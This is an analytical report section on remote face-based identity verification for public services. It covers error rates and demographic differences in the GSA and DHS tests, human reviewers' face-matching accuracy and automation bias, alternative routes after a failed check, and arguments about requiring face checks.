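Failures at different steps are not independent, since a scratched lens can spoil both the document photo and the selfie. If 2% of people fail each of five steps, the overall pass rate is 98% when the same people fail every step and 90% when nobody fails more than one. More overlap means fewer people fail overall, but those who do have several problems to fix before they can pass.

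Small differences between groups at each step also add up. If a second group fails each step 4% of the time instead of 2%, 18.5% of its members fail overall, compared with 9.6% of the first group, a difference of about nine percentage points.

There are 105 million online Social Security accounts, according to *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026). If every account holder had to pass online identity proofing once, each percentage point of wrongful rejections would affect about a million people.

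### The GSA equity study

The best public test of complete services comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov sign-in service. GSA tested whether remote identity proofing creates barriers for some groups. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for five commercial products.

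GSA recruited participants between August 2023 and April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels. It sought people from across the US states and territories so that the test would cover most types of state identity card. It aimed for 4,000 people, and 3,991 completed the study. Participants reported their own race, age, gender and skin tone, then photographed their identity card and took a selfie for each product, in random order. They used their own phones in their own surroundings, which makes the study much more realistic than a laboratory test.

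The researchers gave the suppliers animal names.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Error bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
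| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Three of the five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested. Even the best product rejected more than 10% of genuine users, so using a NIST-tested algorithm did not guarantee a good service.

Fatima and colleagues used the error bounds to decide whether a product treated groups equally. There were 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, and three each by age and skin tone. If the researchers had tested each group separately at the usual 95% level, and the tests were independent, there would have been a 49% probability per product that at least one group looked unusual purely by chance.

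To avoid this, they used bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of the same size from the list of participants, with some people appearing several times and others not at all. They calculated each group's rejection rate in this sample, compared it with the group's original rate, and recorded the largest difference for any group. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate how far chance alone could move the most extreme group. They then set a margin that only the top 2.5% of these differences exceeded, and added it to and subtracted it from the product's overall rejection rate. A group whose rate falls outside those bounds counts as evidence that the product is inequitable.

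Dingo therefore rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, at least a third above its average of 15.8%. Its result for the darkest skin tones is probably not a separate finding, because many of the same people would be in both groups. Wombat rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. No product had a gender or age group outside its bounds.

A product within its bounds may still treat groups quite differently. Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still counted as equitable. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about age estimation software, NIST's guidelines don't allow any group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. That limit is for face comparison, but if it applied to the whole service, it would be 13.1% for Marmot, stricter than the study's upper bound, and 17.9% for Badger, whose upper bound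 was 22.2%. The bounds are wide partly because some groups were small. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and three products besides Dingo had rejection rates for them close to the upper bound. A larger study might well have found more differences.

The overall rates could overstate or understate those of a real service. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't move to better light and try again after a rejection. But the analysis leaves out everyone who gave up partway, and Fatima and colleagues suspect these people were less comfortable with the technology. The paper gives no results for fraud, so a buyer can't tell whether Marmot rejected fewer people because it was better or more lenient.

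The paper also doesn't show which step caused the rejections. Dingo's higher rejection rate for Black participants could come from the selfie, the liveness check or the matching algorithm, and each would need a different remedy. In September 2024 GSA described the results as preliminary and expected to publish a final report in 2025 analyzing every step, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). No such report appears to be public.

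### Testing each step separately

The Department of Homeland Security has tested the steps one at a time, which the GSA paper did not do. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) covered document authentication, face matching and liveness checks, and its successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), repeated all three in 2025 and early 2026. Both took place at the Maryland Test Facility and gave suppliers aliases, although several of the more successful suppliers later identified themselves.

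Document checks caused the most problems. In RIVTD, 12 systems examined about 1,000 genuine US identity cards and 1,000 fakes. The department never released detailed results, but Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that performance depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%.

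The seven document systems tested in RIVR rejected from 0.6% to more than 97% of genuine cards, and four missed the Department of Homeland Security's minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The system that rejected the most genuine cards still accepted over 10% of the fakes, and the one that rejected the fewest accepted 13.8% of them.

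Accounts differ on which documents the test used. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California. *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement by Microblink, which sells document checks, refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. If results depend on the issuing state, results from two states would be weak evidence about the other 48.

Matching went much better. RIVTD tested 16 systems on selfies and identity cards from 1,633 volunteers, and Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports a median false non-match rate (FNMR) of around 0.2%. Finding the face on the card and making a template from it was harder. Only six systems failed at this less than 1% of the time, and three failed on more than half of the cards. Rotated images were a common cause. Failures at this step made up 55% of all errors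 in the matching test, so a supplier that quotes only its FNMR may be leaving out most of the failures.

The gap between good and bad products was just as wide in RIVR. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, but three had an FNMR above 50%. A failure rate that high suggests a faulty configuration more than a weak algorithm, as the department's researchers also suspected.

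Differences between groups at the matching step were small. In RIVTD, the highest median FNMR for any group was 0.35%, for Black participants with selfies taken under controlled conditions. With uncontrolled selfies, some combinations of system and phone failed more often to make a template for men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin. In RIVR, most suppliers had consistently low failure rates when extracting the face from the card, but a couple had demographic differences at that step. These figures cover only honest users, so they don't include the much larger differences in false matches that NIST found.

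### The liveness check

Liveness checks stop some genuine users as well as impostors. Active checks require the user to blink or turn their head, for example, while passive checks analyse an ordinary image or video.

In RIVTD, the department asked suppliers to reject no more than 3% of genuine users, with a goal of 1%. None of the six active systems met the 3% limit. Their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, and the median system passed 85% of genuine users. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit, and the median one made no errors, although the worst rejected 38% of users.

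The comparison favors the passive systems because volunteers used the active systems themselves, while the passive ones received existing images that staff had helped to take in good light. RIVR's results also suggest that some passive systems reject few people because they are lenient. Eight of the 12 passive systems in that test met the limit for rejecting genuine users, by then 5%, but only one met the limit for accepting attacks (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* has the full results). That system rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so it is possible to meet both limits.

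Active checks in RIVTD wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. The rate was significantly higher for older users in 10 of 12 combinations of system and phone, but it didn't vary consistently by sex, race or skin tone. Paravision, which sells a competing passive system, says the department again found higher error rates among older users with some active systems in RIVR. One possible reason is that older people are less used to following instructions on a phone while holding it at the right distance, but the published results don't test this.

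The GSA study, by contrast, found no difference by age. This may be because some of its products used passive checks, or because older people who struggled gave up and dropped out of the data. Its method could also have missed a gap as large as the one between 9% and 20%, because each rate is 5.5 points from their midpoint, which is within the margins for Badger and Hedgehog.

### Combining the steps

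The department also evaluated how 3,024 combinations of the RIVTD products would perform. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. These figures come from *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) by SAIC, whose laboratory worked on the tests. SAIC also sells testing and uses the figures to argue for more of it.

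The number 3,024 equals 12 × 12 × 21, which would fit every combination of the 12 document systems, the 12 matching systems that could compare a selfie with a card, and the 21 liveness checks. If the department got the number this way, the median includes many combinations that no sensible buyer would choose, such as a good liveness check with one of the two matching systems that failed on over 90% of genuine pairs. The 46% is therefore a warning about buying untested components rather than an estimate of how existing services perform. Four of GSA's five products did far better.

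A service can choose its components well and still reject many genuine users. Suppose it combines a document check that wrongly rejects 10% of genuine cards, the top of the department's recommended range, with a median active liveness check and a median matching system. If failures are independent, the service will accept about 76% of genuine users (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.998). Eliminating every matching error would raise that share by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

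### Lighting, phones and old photos

Most liveness tests use well-lit images, but people also apply in the evening. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine passive systems from different suppliers on images of 634 volunteers, taken with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The suppliers had again set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users.

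| Conditions | Average rejection rate | Median | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guidance | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Office brightness, automatic capture without staff | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Very dim light, with staff guidance | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate these effects from differences between suppliers and phones. Dim light multiplied the odds of rejection by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. For a typical system, that raises the rejection rate from 1.4% in office lighting to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The result for automatic capture is less convincing than the one for dim light because the automatic captures also had warmer light from a different direction, which may account for some of the increase.

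The phone mattered nearly as much as the supplier. One system rejected nobody in office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Another system did worst on the Samsung. No phone was best for every system, so an agency can't solve the problem by telling applicants which model to use. All three phones were fairly new when the researchers took the images in 2024. Results for old or cheap phones could be worse, so an agency that serves people on low incomes would need to test those phones too.

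Howard and colleagues warn that an agency facing complaints from genuine users may loosen a fragile liveness check, which would then miss more attacks even in good light. Pressure to tighten checks is also growing. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department is extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Suppliers that tighten their checks in response could reject more genuine users.

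The age of the document photo has had much less attention, and neither GSA nor the department appears to have published error rates by photo age. NIST's results for mugshots taken 12 or more years apart suggest that ageing alone causes few failures with a good algorithm, but a mugshot is a large, clear image. The photo on an identity card is small, and the phone photographs it through a laminate that may be scratched or reflect light. An old card is likely to be worn as well as have an out-of-date photo, and the two problems could make each other worse.

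A service that reads the photo from a passport chip gets the original digital image, without a second photograph. Such a service therefore probably performs better than the American results for documents suggest, at least for applicants who have a passport and a phone that can read its chip.

### People the tests leave out

There seem to be no published error rates from any of these tests for people with facial differences, such as scars, paralysis or a condition that changes the shape of the face. GSA and the department grouped people by age, sex, race and skin tone. Even a complete failure for a small group would barely change their averages. If one person in 1,000 could never pass, that would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rejection rate, and a liveness test with 660 volunteers would probably include one such person or none.

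Judging from how the software works, unusual facial features could make it harder to find the face or locate the eyes and mouth. Quality checks may then mistake a drooping eyelid or an asymmetrical mouth for a fault in the photo. A passive liveness check trained on typical faces might classify scarred or grafted skin as a mask, although nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

The comparison itself may be easier. A facial difference that appears in both the document photo and the selfie could help the algorithm tell the person apart from others. The risk of error is greater when an accident or surgery has changed the person's face since the document photo was taken. Grother lists injury among the remaining causes of matching errors.

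An active liveness check is a more definite barrier. Someone whose facial paralysis prevents blinking can't pass a test that requires a blink, however many times they try. India's Supreme Court has ruled in a case about this, which a later section covers. Someone who can't turn their head has the same problem with a check that requires head movements. Passive checks don't require movement on command, so they are better for these users, provided the checks accept their faces.

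Blind and partially sighted people have difficulty earlier in the process, because they may not be able to see whether the card or their face is in the frame. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a paper on their experience of identity checks in US government services, describes research on the subject as sparse and highlights the barriers that selfie comparison creates for people who can't complete visual tasks. The automatic capture app in Howard and colleagues' test also relied on on-screen instructions. A blind applicant who gives up at this stage never submits an image, so the error rates of the liveness check and the matching algorithm don't include the failure.

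## Human review and alternative routes after a failed check

A common defence of automated face checks is that a person can correct the software's mistakes, and for some failures this is plausible. An examiner can see at a glance that the mouth in a rejected photo is closed, or that an applicant photographed an identity card upside down. Reviewing a failed face verification is harder, because the reviewer has to decide whether a stranger is the person in a photo, and most people are worse at this than they expect.

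### How well passport officers match faces

People easily recognise friends and relatives in bad photos, which may be why they overestimate how well they can identify strangers from photos. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office who compared faces as part of their daily work. They averaged more than eight years' experience, and all but three had completed a short training module on identifying people from photos.

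In the first test, 34 students acted as applicants at the desks of 30 officers. For each student, a laptop showed the officer either that student's photo or one of a similar-looking student for ten seconds. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Real cases are often harder. The test photos were only a few days old, and the researchers picked each fraudulent photo from just 17 people of the same sex, whereas a criminal can look for a closer match.

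Two years later, 27 officers and 38 untrained students compared new photos of the same people with two-year-old photos or official identity photos. They correctly identified only 70.9% of same-person pairs and 89.4% of different-person pairs. The officers took longer to decide but were not significantly more accurate overall. They were slightly better at matching a new photo to the same person's official one, probably the part of the test closest to their work. On a standard face matching test, officers averaged 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

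Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Some officers scored 100% and others below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%, so the researchers recommended selecting staff by ability. The Australian Passport Office has since used face matching tests in recruitment, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks*.

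Reviewers' errors affect security as well as convenience, because reviewers see both the honest applicants and the impostors that the software rejects. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 100 impostors apply, and the software has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1% and a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000. It rejects 1,000 honest people and almost certainly all 100 impostors. If officers review every rejection with the error rates of the first Sydney test, they turn away only 60 of the honest people but let in 14 of the impostors. The real numbers would differ, since rejected pairs are presumably harder than average and officers can often consult other records. But an impostor may have a better chance with a reviewer than with the software, and could fail the automated check on purpose to reach one.

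People do even worse when they review the results of a one-to-many search. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes a test in which people looked for a match among candidates that commercial software had selected from real passport photos. Untrained participants made errors on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better. This is a problem for duplicate searches, where NIST's guidelines rely on a human reviewer to protect honest applicants from false hits.

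### Specialists and newer algorithms

Some people are much better at matching faces than others. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared five groups of people with four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photos. The groups included forensic facial examiners, who make detailed comparisons that courts can use as evidence, and facial reviewers, who make faster ones, for example to give police a lead. They also included super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, and students. The students took the test in one session, while the other groups had three months.

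The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Who or what compared the faces | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 |
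| Second algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the accuracy of students to that of forensic examiners. However, the accuracy of the human groups overlapped a good deal. About a third of the examiners were more accurate than the best algorithm, but at least one was less accurate than the median student, so professional status does not guarantee ability.

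Accurate expert review can also be slow. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports that forensic examiners had an average AUC of 0.91 on a professional test, compared with 0.88 for both super-recognisers and ten open-source algorithms, and 0.76 for novices. Forensic laboratories that submitted a joint answer averaged 0.97. But the examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on 20 comparisons, or about 26 minutes on each, which is too long for a border gate. Super-recognisers took 1.1 hours, but they tended to answer "same person" and made some of their errors with great confidence.

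*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023) tested two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, on 20 pairs of frontal photos of Black and white people. Neither system made an error, while 105 untrained people had median AUCs of 0.60 to 0.67. The researchers had chosen pairs that people and an older algorithm found difficult, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary photos. An open-source algorithm was also perfect on the white faces but had an AUC of 0.72 on the Black faces, so a good result for one product is weak evidence of how another will perform.

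A typical clerk is therefore unlikely to correct a modern algorithm's mistake just by comparing the same two good photos. If the document photo is poor, both the clerk and the algorithm may get it wrong.

### The other-race effect

Human reviewers are also more accurate with some demographic groups than others. People tend to recognise faces from their own racial group better than faces from groups they know less well. This is called the other-race or cross-race effect. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* (Töredi, Mansour and colleagues) cites a 2001 meta-analysis which found that people were 1.38 times more likely to correctly identify someone of their own race than someone of another race, and 1.50 times less likely to falsely identify them. A 2022 meta-analysis with almost 25,000 participants found an effect of similar size.

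Most of this research tests memory, but a reviewer usually sees both faces at once. *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces* (Wang, Laming and Andrews, 2022) also found the effect in side-by-side comparisons. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Pairs of photos | Asian participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Asian faces, same person | 68% | 58% |
| Asian faces, different people | 75% | 63% |
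| White faces, same person | 69% | 74% |
| White faces, different people | 75% | 79% |

The differences on white faces were statistically significant only when the researchers combined the same-person and different-person pairs. On Asian faces, white participants made more errors on both kinds of pair, so white reviewers might reject more honest Asian applicants and accept more impostors.

The other-race effect isn't universal. *Investigating the other race effect* (2023) reports that white participants in Britain were equally accurate with Black and white faces, while Black participants were more accurate with Black faces. Töredi and colleagues suggest that the effect depends partly on whether the viewer belongs to a majority or a minority, since minorities have more contact with majority faces and more reason to tell them apart. But contact alone seems to explain only about 2% of the variation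 in the size of the effect.

Training may not remove human reviewers' lower accuracy on faces of other races. Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024), in *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers*, found that forensic examiners did better than untrained people on faces of their own race but about the same on faces of other races. An agency therefore needs to measure its reviewers' error rates by group, as it should for its software.

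Human review also helps less if people and software have trouble with the same faces. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), both people and academic algorithms verified men more accurately than women. Many algorithms produce the most false matches for East Asian women, whose faces a white reviewer may also struggle to tell apart.

### How the software's verdict influences reviewers

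Reviewers usually know what the software decided, and this changes their own decisions. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces to compare. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from either a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no useful information.

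| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | Different people accepted as a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before they called a pair a match, much like moving an algorithm's threshold, but did not make them noticeably worse at telling faces apart. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

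A reviewer who knows that a check failed has in effect seen the label "different people", so the second opinion is not fully independent and an honest applicant starts at a slight disadvantage. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people were generally more accurate when the system left a case unresolved than when it gave the wrong answer. The system's answer also influences people more when faces are harder to see, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

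Real software is usually right, so following it should help on average. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces each, then showed them a simulated system's answers and let them change their own. The participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but copying every answer from the system would have left 774 errors across all participants instead of about 2,100.

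Participants were also poor at catching the system's errors. On pairs the system got wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer 138 times. They were most likely to do this when their first answer had been a guess, yet an agency most needs an independent opinion in difficult cases.

Most such experiments use equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, but impostors are rare in real checks. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people missed about a quarter of impostors when half of all pairs were impostors, and nearly half when only 10% were. Its own experiments also used 10% impostor pairs, with faces that reflected London's ethnic mix and a real algorithm that made no errors on those pairs. Participants knew that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests,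 yet none matched its perfect score.

Mueller and colleagues showed one group the algorithm's similarity score and another only its verdict ("match" or "no match"). Both groups were about equally good at telling faces apart, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more impostors. Those who saw the score relied on the algorithm less when the score was close to the threshold. Showing reviewers the score and the threshold therefore seems better than showing only the verdict, although none of the participants were border officers.

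### When people and software do better together

Results are best when the examiner and the algorithm judge a pair of faces separately and a simple rule combines their judgements. Phillips and colleagues converted each algorithm's scores to the examiners' rating scale, which runs from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and averaged the algorithm's rating with the examiner's. If an examiner gives a pair +1 and the algorithm gives it −3, the average is −1, which suggests different people.

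One examiner combined with the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0 on 20 pairs, better than two examiners together, though the combination could still fail in practice. Adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner's judgement did not help. Averaging works best when the examiner and the algorithm are both accurate but make different mistakes, and Mueller and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between people's similarity ratings and the scores the algorithm gave the same faces.

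A passport office could have examiners record their own judgement before they see the software's result. This would be harder at a border, where an officer has only seconds. In either setting, a reviewer can add more by finding new evidence, such as an earlier passport photo or a second document, than by looking again at the two images the software has already compared.

### What makes an alternative route real

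An alternative route lets someone obtain the same service without passing the automated face check. To be more than nominal, it has to meet four conditions:

- The agency tells the applicant about it, at the latest when the check fails.
- It leads to the same service, not a reduced or temporary one.
- It takes comparable time and money.
- It does not rely on the photo that caused the failure.

The last condition matters because a person with a poor document photo may fail every retry. The others prevent an agency from leaving the people it rejects, who may come disproportionately from particular groups, to deal with the software's errors. Later sections discuss whether the law requires such a route and whether consent is free without one.

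| Route | Applicant knows about it | Same service | Comparable time and money | Independent of the failed photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override button beside a warning | Yes, but the warning may deter use | Yes, if an examiner accepts the photo | Yes, unless the application is delayed | No |
| Staffed border lane | Yes, if signs or staff direct people there | Yes | Yes, if the queue is short | Only if the officer can use other evidence |
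| Video call with an agent | Only if the service offers it clearly | Yes, if the agent can approve the application | Depends on the wait | Only if the agent can use other evidence |
| Visit to a distant office | Only if the service offers it clearly | Yes | No | Yes, if staff can use other evidence |

British passport applicants can use an override button to appeal a failed photo check, which means a person looks at the same photo again. That is enough if the software mistook a closed mouth for an open one, but someone whose photo is actually bad needs an easy way to provide a new one. The warning should also say what will happen next, so that people with good photos aren't afraid to continue.

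*Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that automated border systems operate under human supervisors who can override them. But an officer in a staffed lane who only compares the traveller with the same passport photo is repeating the failed check, probably less accurately. The lane becomes a real alternative if the officer can also ask questions, consult earlier records or examine another document. Even then, a traveller who waits an hour while others walk through the gates has not received comparable treatment.

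On a video call, an agent can help with lighting and camera position, and can recognise that someone is unable to blink on command. But the caller still needs a camera and a decent connection, so the call may not help a person whose phone caused the original failure. It also fails the fourth condition if the agent has to rely on the same worn identity card.

The wait depends largely on the number of agents. The best product in the GSA study rejected 10.5% of genuine users, so a service with ten million applicants a year might have to refer about a million of them. At 15 minutes a call, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 156 full-time agents working 1,600 hours a year. Over 250 working days, the agents would have to handle 4,000 calls a day. With enough staff for only 3,600, the backlog would grow by 400 calls a day and reach 8,000 after 20 working days, which is more than two days' work.

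Some callers would give up before then, which would make the queue look shorter. An agency therefore needs to record how many people fail the automated check, how many start the alternative route, how long they wait and how many finish.

A visit to a distant office can meet every other condition for an alternative route but still take more time and money than a check at home. Someone who lives three hours away may lose a day's pay and have to buy a train ticket, while a person who passes at home spends only a few minutes. People who can't drive or who care for someone may be unable to go at all. The agency could bring the route closer by training staff at local post offices or libraries, sending a mobile team or visiting people at home. Paying the fare would reduce the cost but not the time the visit takes.

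## Should public services require a face check?

A government can offer a face check as one way to access a public service, or require it. Speed and accuracy are good reasons to offer one. Requiring one needs more justification, because the requirement also applies to people who can't pass and people who don't want to take the check. Some officials and suppliers want face checks widely used to combat fraud. Auditors and some legislators accept them under conditions, while other legislators, lawyers and welfare workers object to making anyone pass one to get a public service.

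### The case for face checks

Supporters argue that impostors cost the public a lot of money, that face checks stop many of them, that algorithms compare faces better than clerks do, and that a check at home saves applicants a trip.

ID.me, a company that verifies identities for the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), makes the first two claims. *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (Bracken, 2026) quotes the company's spokesperson on "fraud that costs American taxpayers billions each year". IRS investigators identified fraud on that scale, more than $9.1 billion from tax and financial crimes in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

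But that total isn't limited to impersonation. A business owner who hides income while filing under their own name would pass any face check. The total also leaves out fraud that investigators missed, so it can't be used as an upper or lower estimate of what face checks could save. ID.me's statement is also weaker evidence because the company sells identity checks.

Identity fraud also harms the people whose names the impostors use, and they should be counted alongside the honest people a face check turns away. Erin Collins, who leads an independent watchdog office inside the IRS, found that identity theft victims waited an average of nearly 20 months, and that more than 500,000 of their cases were still pending at the end of the 2026 filing season (The Center Square reports both figures).

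The second premise, that face checks reduce fraud, has little public evidence behind it. ID.me officials told GAO that broader use of biometrics reduces fraud, but neither the company nor the IRS seems to have published how much fraud the face comparison itself prevents. GAO found that the IRS couldn't show it had set measurable goals for its identity checks or evaluated their results. Some of the data must exist, because ID.me sends the IRS an hourly report of fraudsters who got past its checks. To measure the effect on fraud, the IRS would also need to know how many impostors gave up and how many switched to phone or post.

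India's government makes a similar claim about face checks for food rations. The Press Information Bureau, its press office, says that verification "eliminates ghost entries", meaning names on the list that don't belong to a real person. A face check could well do this, but it can't stop a worker from recording a full ration and handing over half. BOOM, an Indian news site, reports that the ministry in charge has published no data on how many fraudulent claims the system has prevented.

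The third premise is largely true of the photo comparison, since good algorithms are better than most people at matching two photos of a stranger. It is less true of the whole service, because even the best product in the GSA study rejected more than 10% of genuine users.

The fourth premise is probably the strongest. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, warns that bad online services push people towards "more costly and often less secure phone, in-person, or paper-based interactions". Pensioners in India regularly have to prove that they are still alive. They can do this from home with a digital life certificate, which is a real gain for someone who can hardly walk. Almost 60% of the certificates generated in November 2025 used face authentication, according to the Ministry of Electronics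 & IT's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025).

Those certificates use Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which has about 1.34 billion living holders. Its face authentication total reached two billion transactions on 10 August 2025, having doubled in six months (Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Sets New Benchmark* (2025)). There were 186 million in August 2025 alone, compared with 60.4 million a year earlier (Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI records 221 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in August 2025* (2025)). The system works for a great many people, but these counts don't measure how many tried and failed, or how many had another option.

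Even if all four premises are true, they support offering face checks more than requiring them. Supporters can reply that an optional check doesn't protect anyone, because an impostor will choose the easier route. This reply has some merit. Suppose a face check and an interview each wrongly reject 10% of honest people, and an impostor has a 1% chance of passing the face check and a 5% chance of passing the interview. If the results are independent, the policies compare as follows.

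| Policy | Honest people rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Face check and interview both required | 19% | 0.05% |
| Face check required | 10% | 1% |
| Either one is enough | 1% | About 6% |

An alternative route therefore makes the service somewhat less secure unless it is as hard to fool as the face check. But the agency can reduce this loss of security by improving the interview, for example by having staff inspect the document in person, and still reject very few honest people.

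### Who fails the other identity checks

Opponents of face checks seldom ask who would fail whatever check is used instead. Supporters do raise this, but they tend not to mention that people often have to pass the face check as well as the older checks.

Before 2021, the IRS used a knowledge-based check, in which applicants answered questions about themselves, such as the details of an old loan. Such questions are hard for people with little credit history, and criminals who have bought stolen records can answer them easily. According to GAO, Charles Rettig, then IRS commissioner, told senators in May 2022 that about 70% of users got through ID.me, compared with about 40% under the old system. If that comparison is fair, the old check, which had no face comparison, excluded about twice the share of users.

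The comparison may not be entirely fair. Rettig was defending the agency's own purchase, and pass rates include impostors, who are supposed to fail. If 100 of every 1,000 users were impostors and ID.me stopped them all, a 70% pass rate would mean that 78% of honest users passed. The same assumption would raise the old system's rate only from 40% to 44%, so impostors alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The two systems also differed in much more than the selfie, including the help available to users.

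ID.me's own measure, the "true pass rate", excludes people who give up and people the company considers very probable fraudsters. It therefore leaves out honest users whom the system mistakes for fraudsters and blind users who can't complete the selfie.

Login.gov, GSA's sign-in service, did not use face matching for years. In 2023 it relied on phone and address checks, third-party data and state driver's licence databases, according to Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics*. These checks don't depend on skin tone, but they are likely to cause problems for people who have just moved, share a phone or don't drive.

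GSA had declined to use facial recognition because of concerns about equity. It learned in January 2022 that Login.gov fell short of the federal standard for higher-risk services, and told other agencies the following month. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA officials misled agencies about Login-dot-gov* (2023), GSA's inspector general objected that this notice led agencies to believe the equity decision was the reason for the shortfall. In fact, several employees had known about the shortfall, and GSA had failed to tell its customers. The concern about equity may have been sincere, but it doesn't excuse that failure.

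GSA also refused face matching without data on who fails each type of check, which an agency needs to choose the fairer one. It began recruiting for its equity study only in August 2023. Biometric Update reported that in October 2024 Login.gov gave agencies the option of one-to-one face matching and gained certification at the higher level. The study's results were still only preliminary then, so the adoption also came before the evidence that should have decided it.

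The IRS says that people verifying their identity with Login.gov for tax purposes need a smartphone or tablet with a camera (a webcam isn't accepted), a Social Security number, a driver's licence, state ID or passport, and a US phone number or mailing address. It directs people to ID.me, a private company, if they don't have a camera phone, live abroad, or have a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number. The people least able to use the government's own service therefore have to use a private one to sign in.

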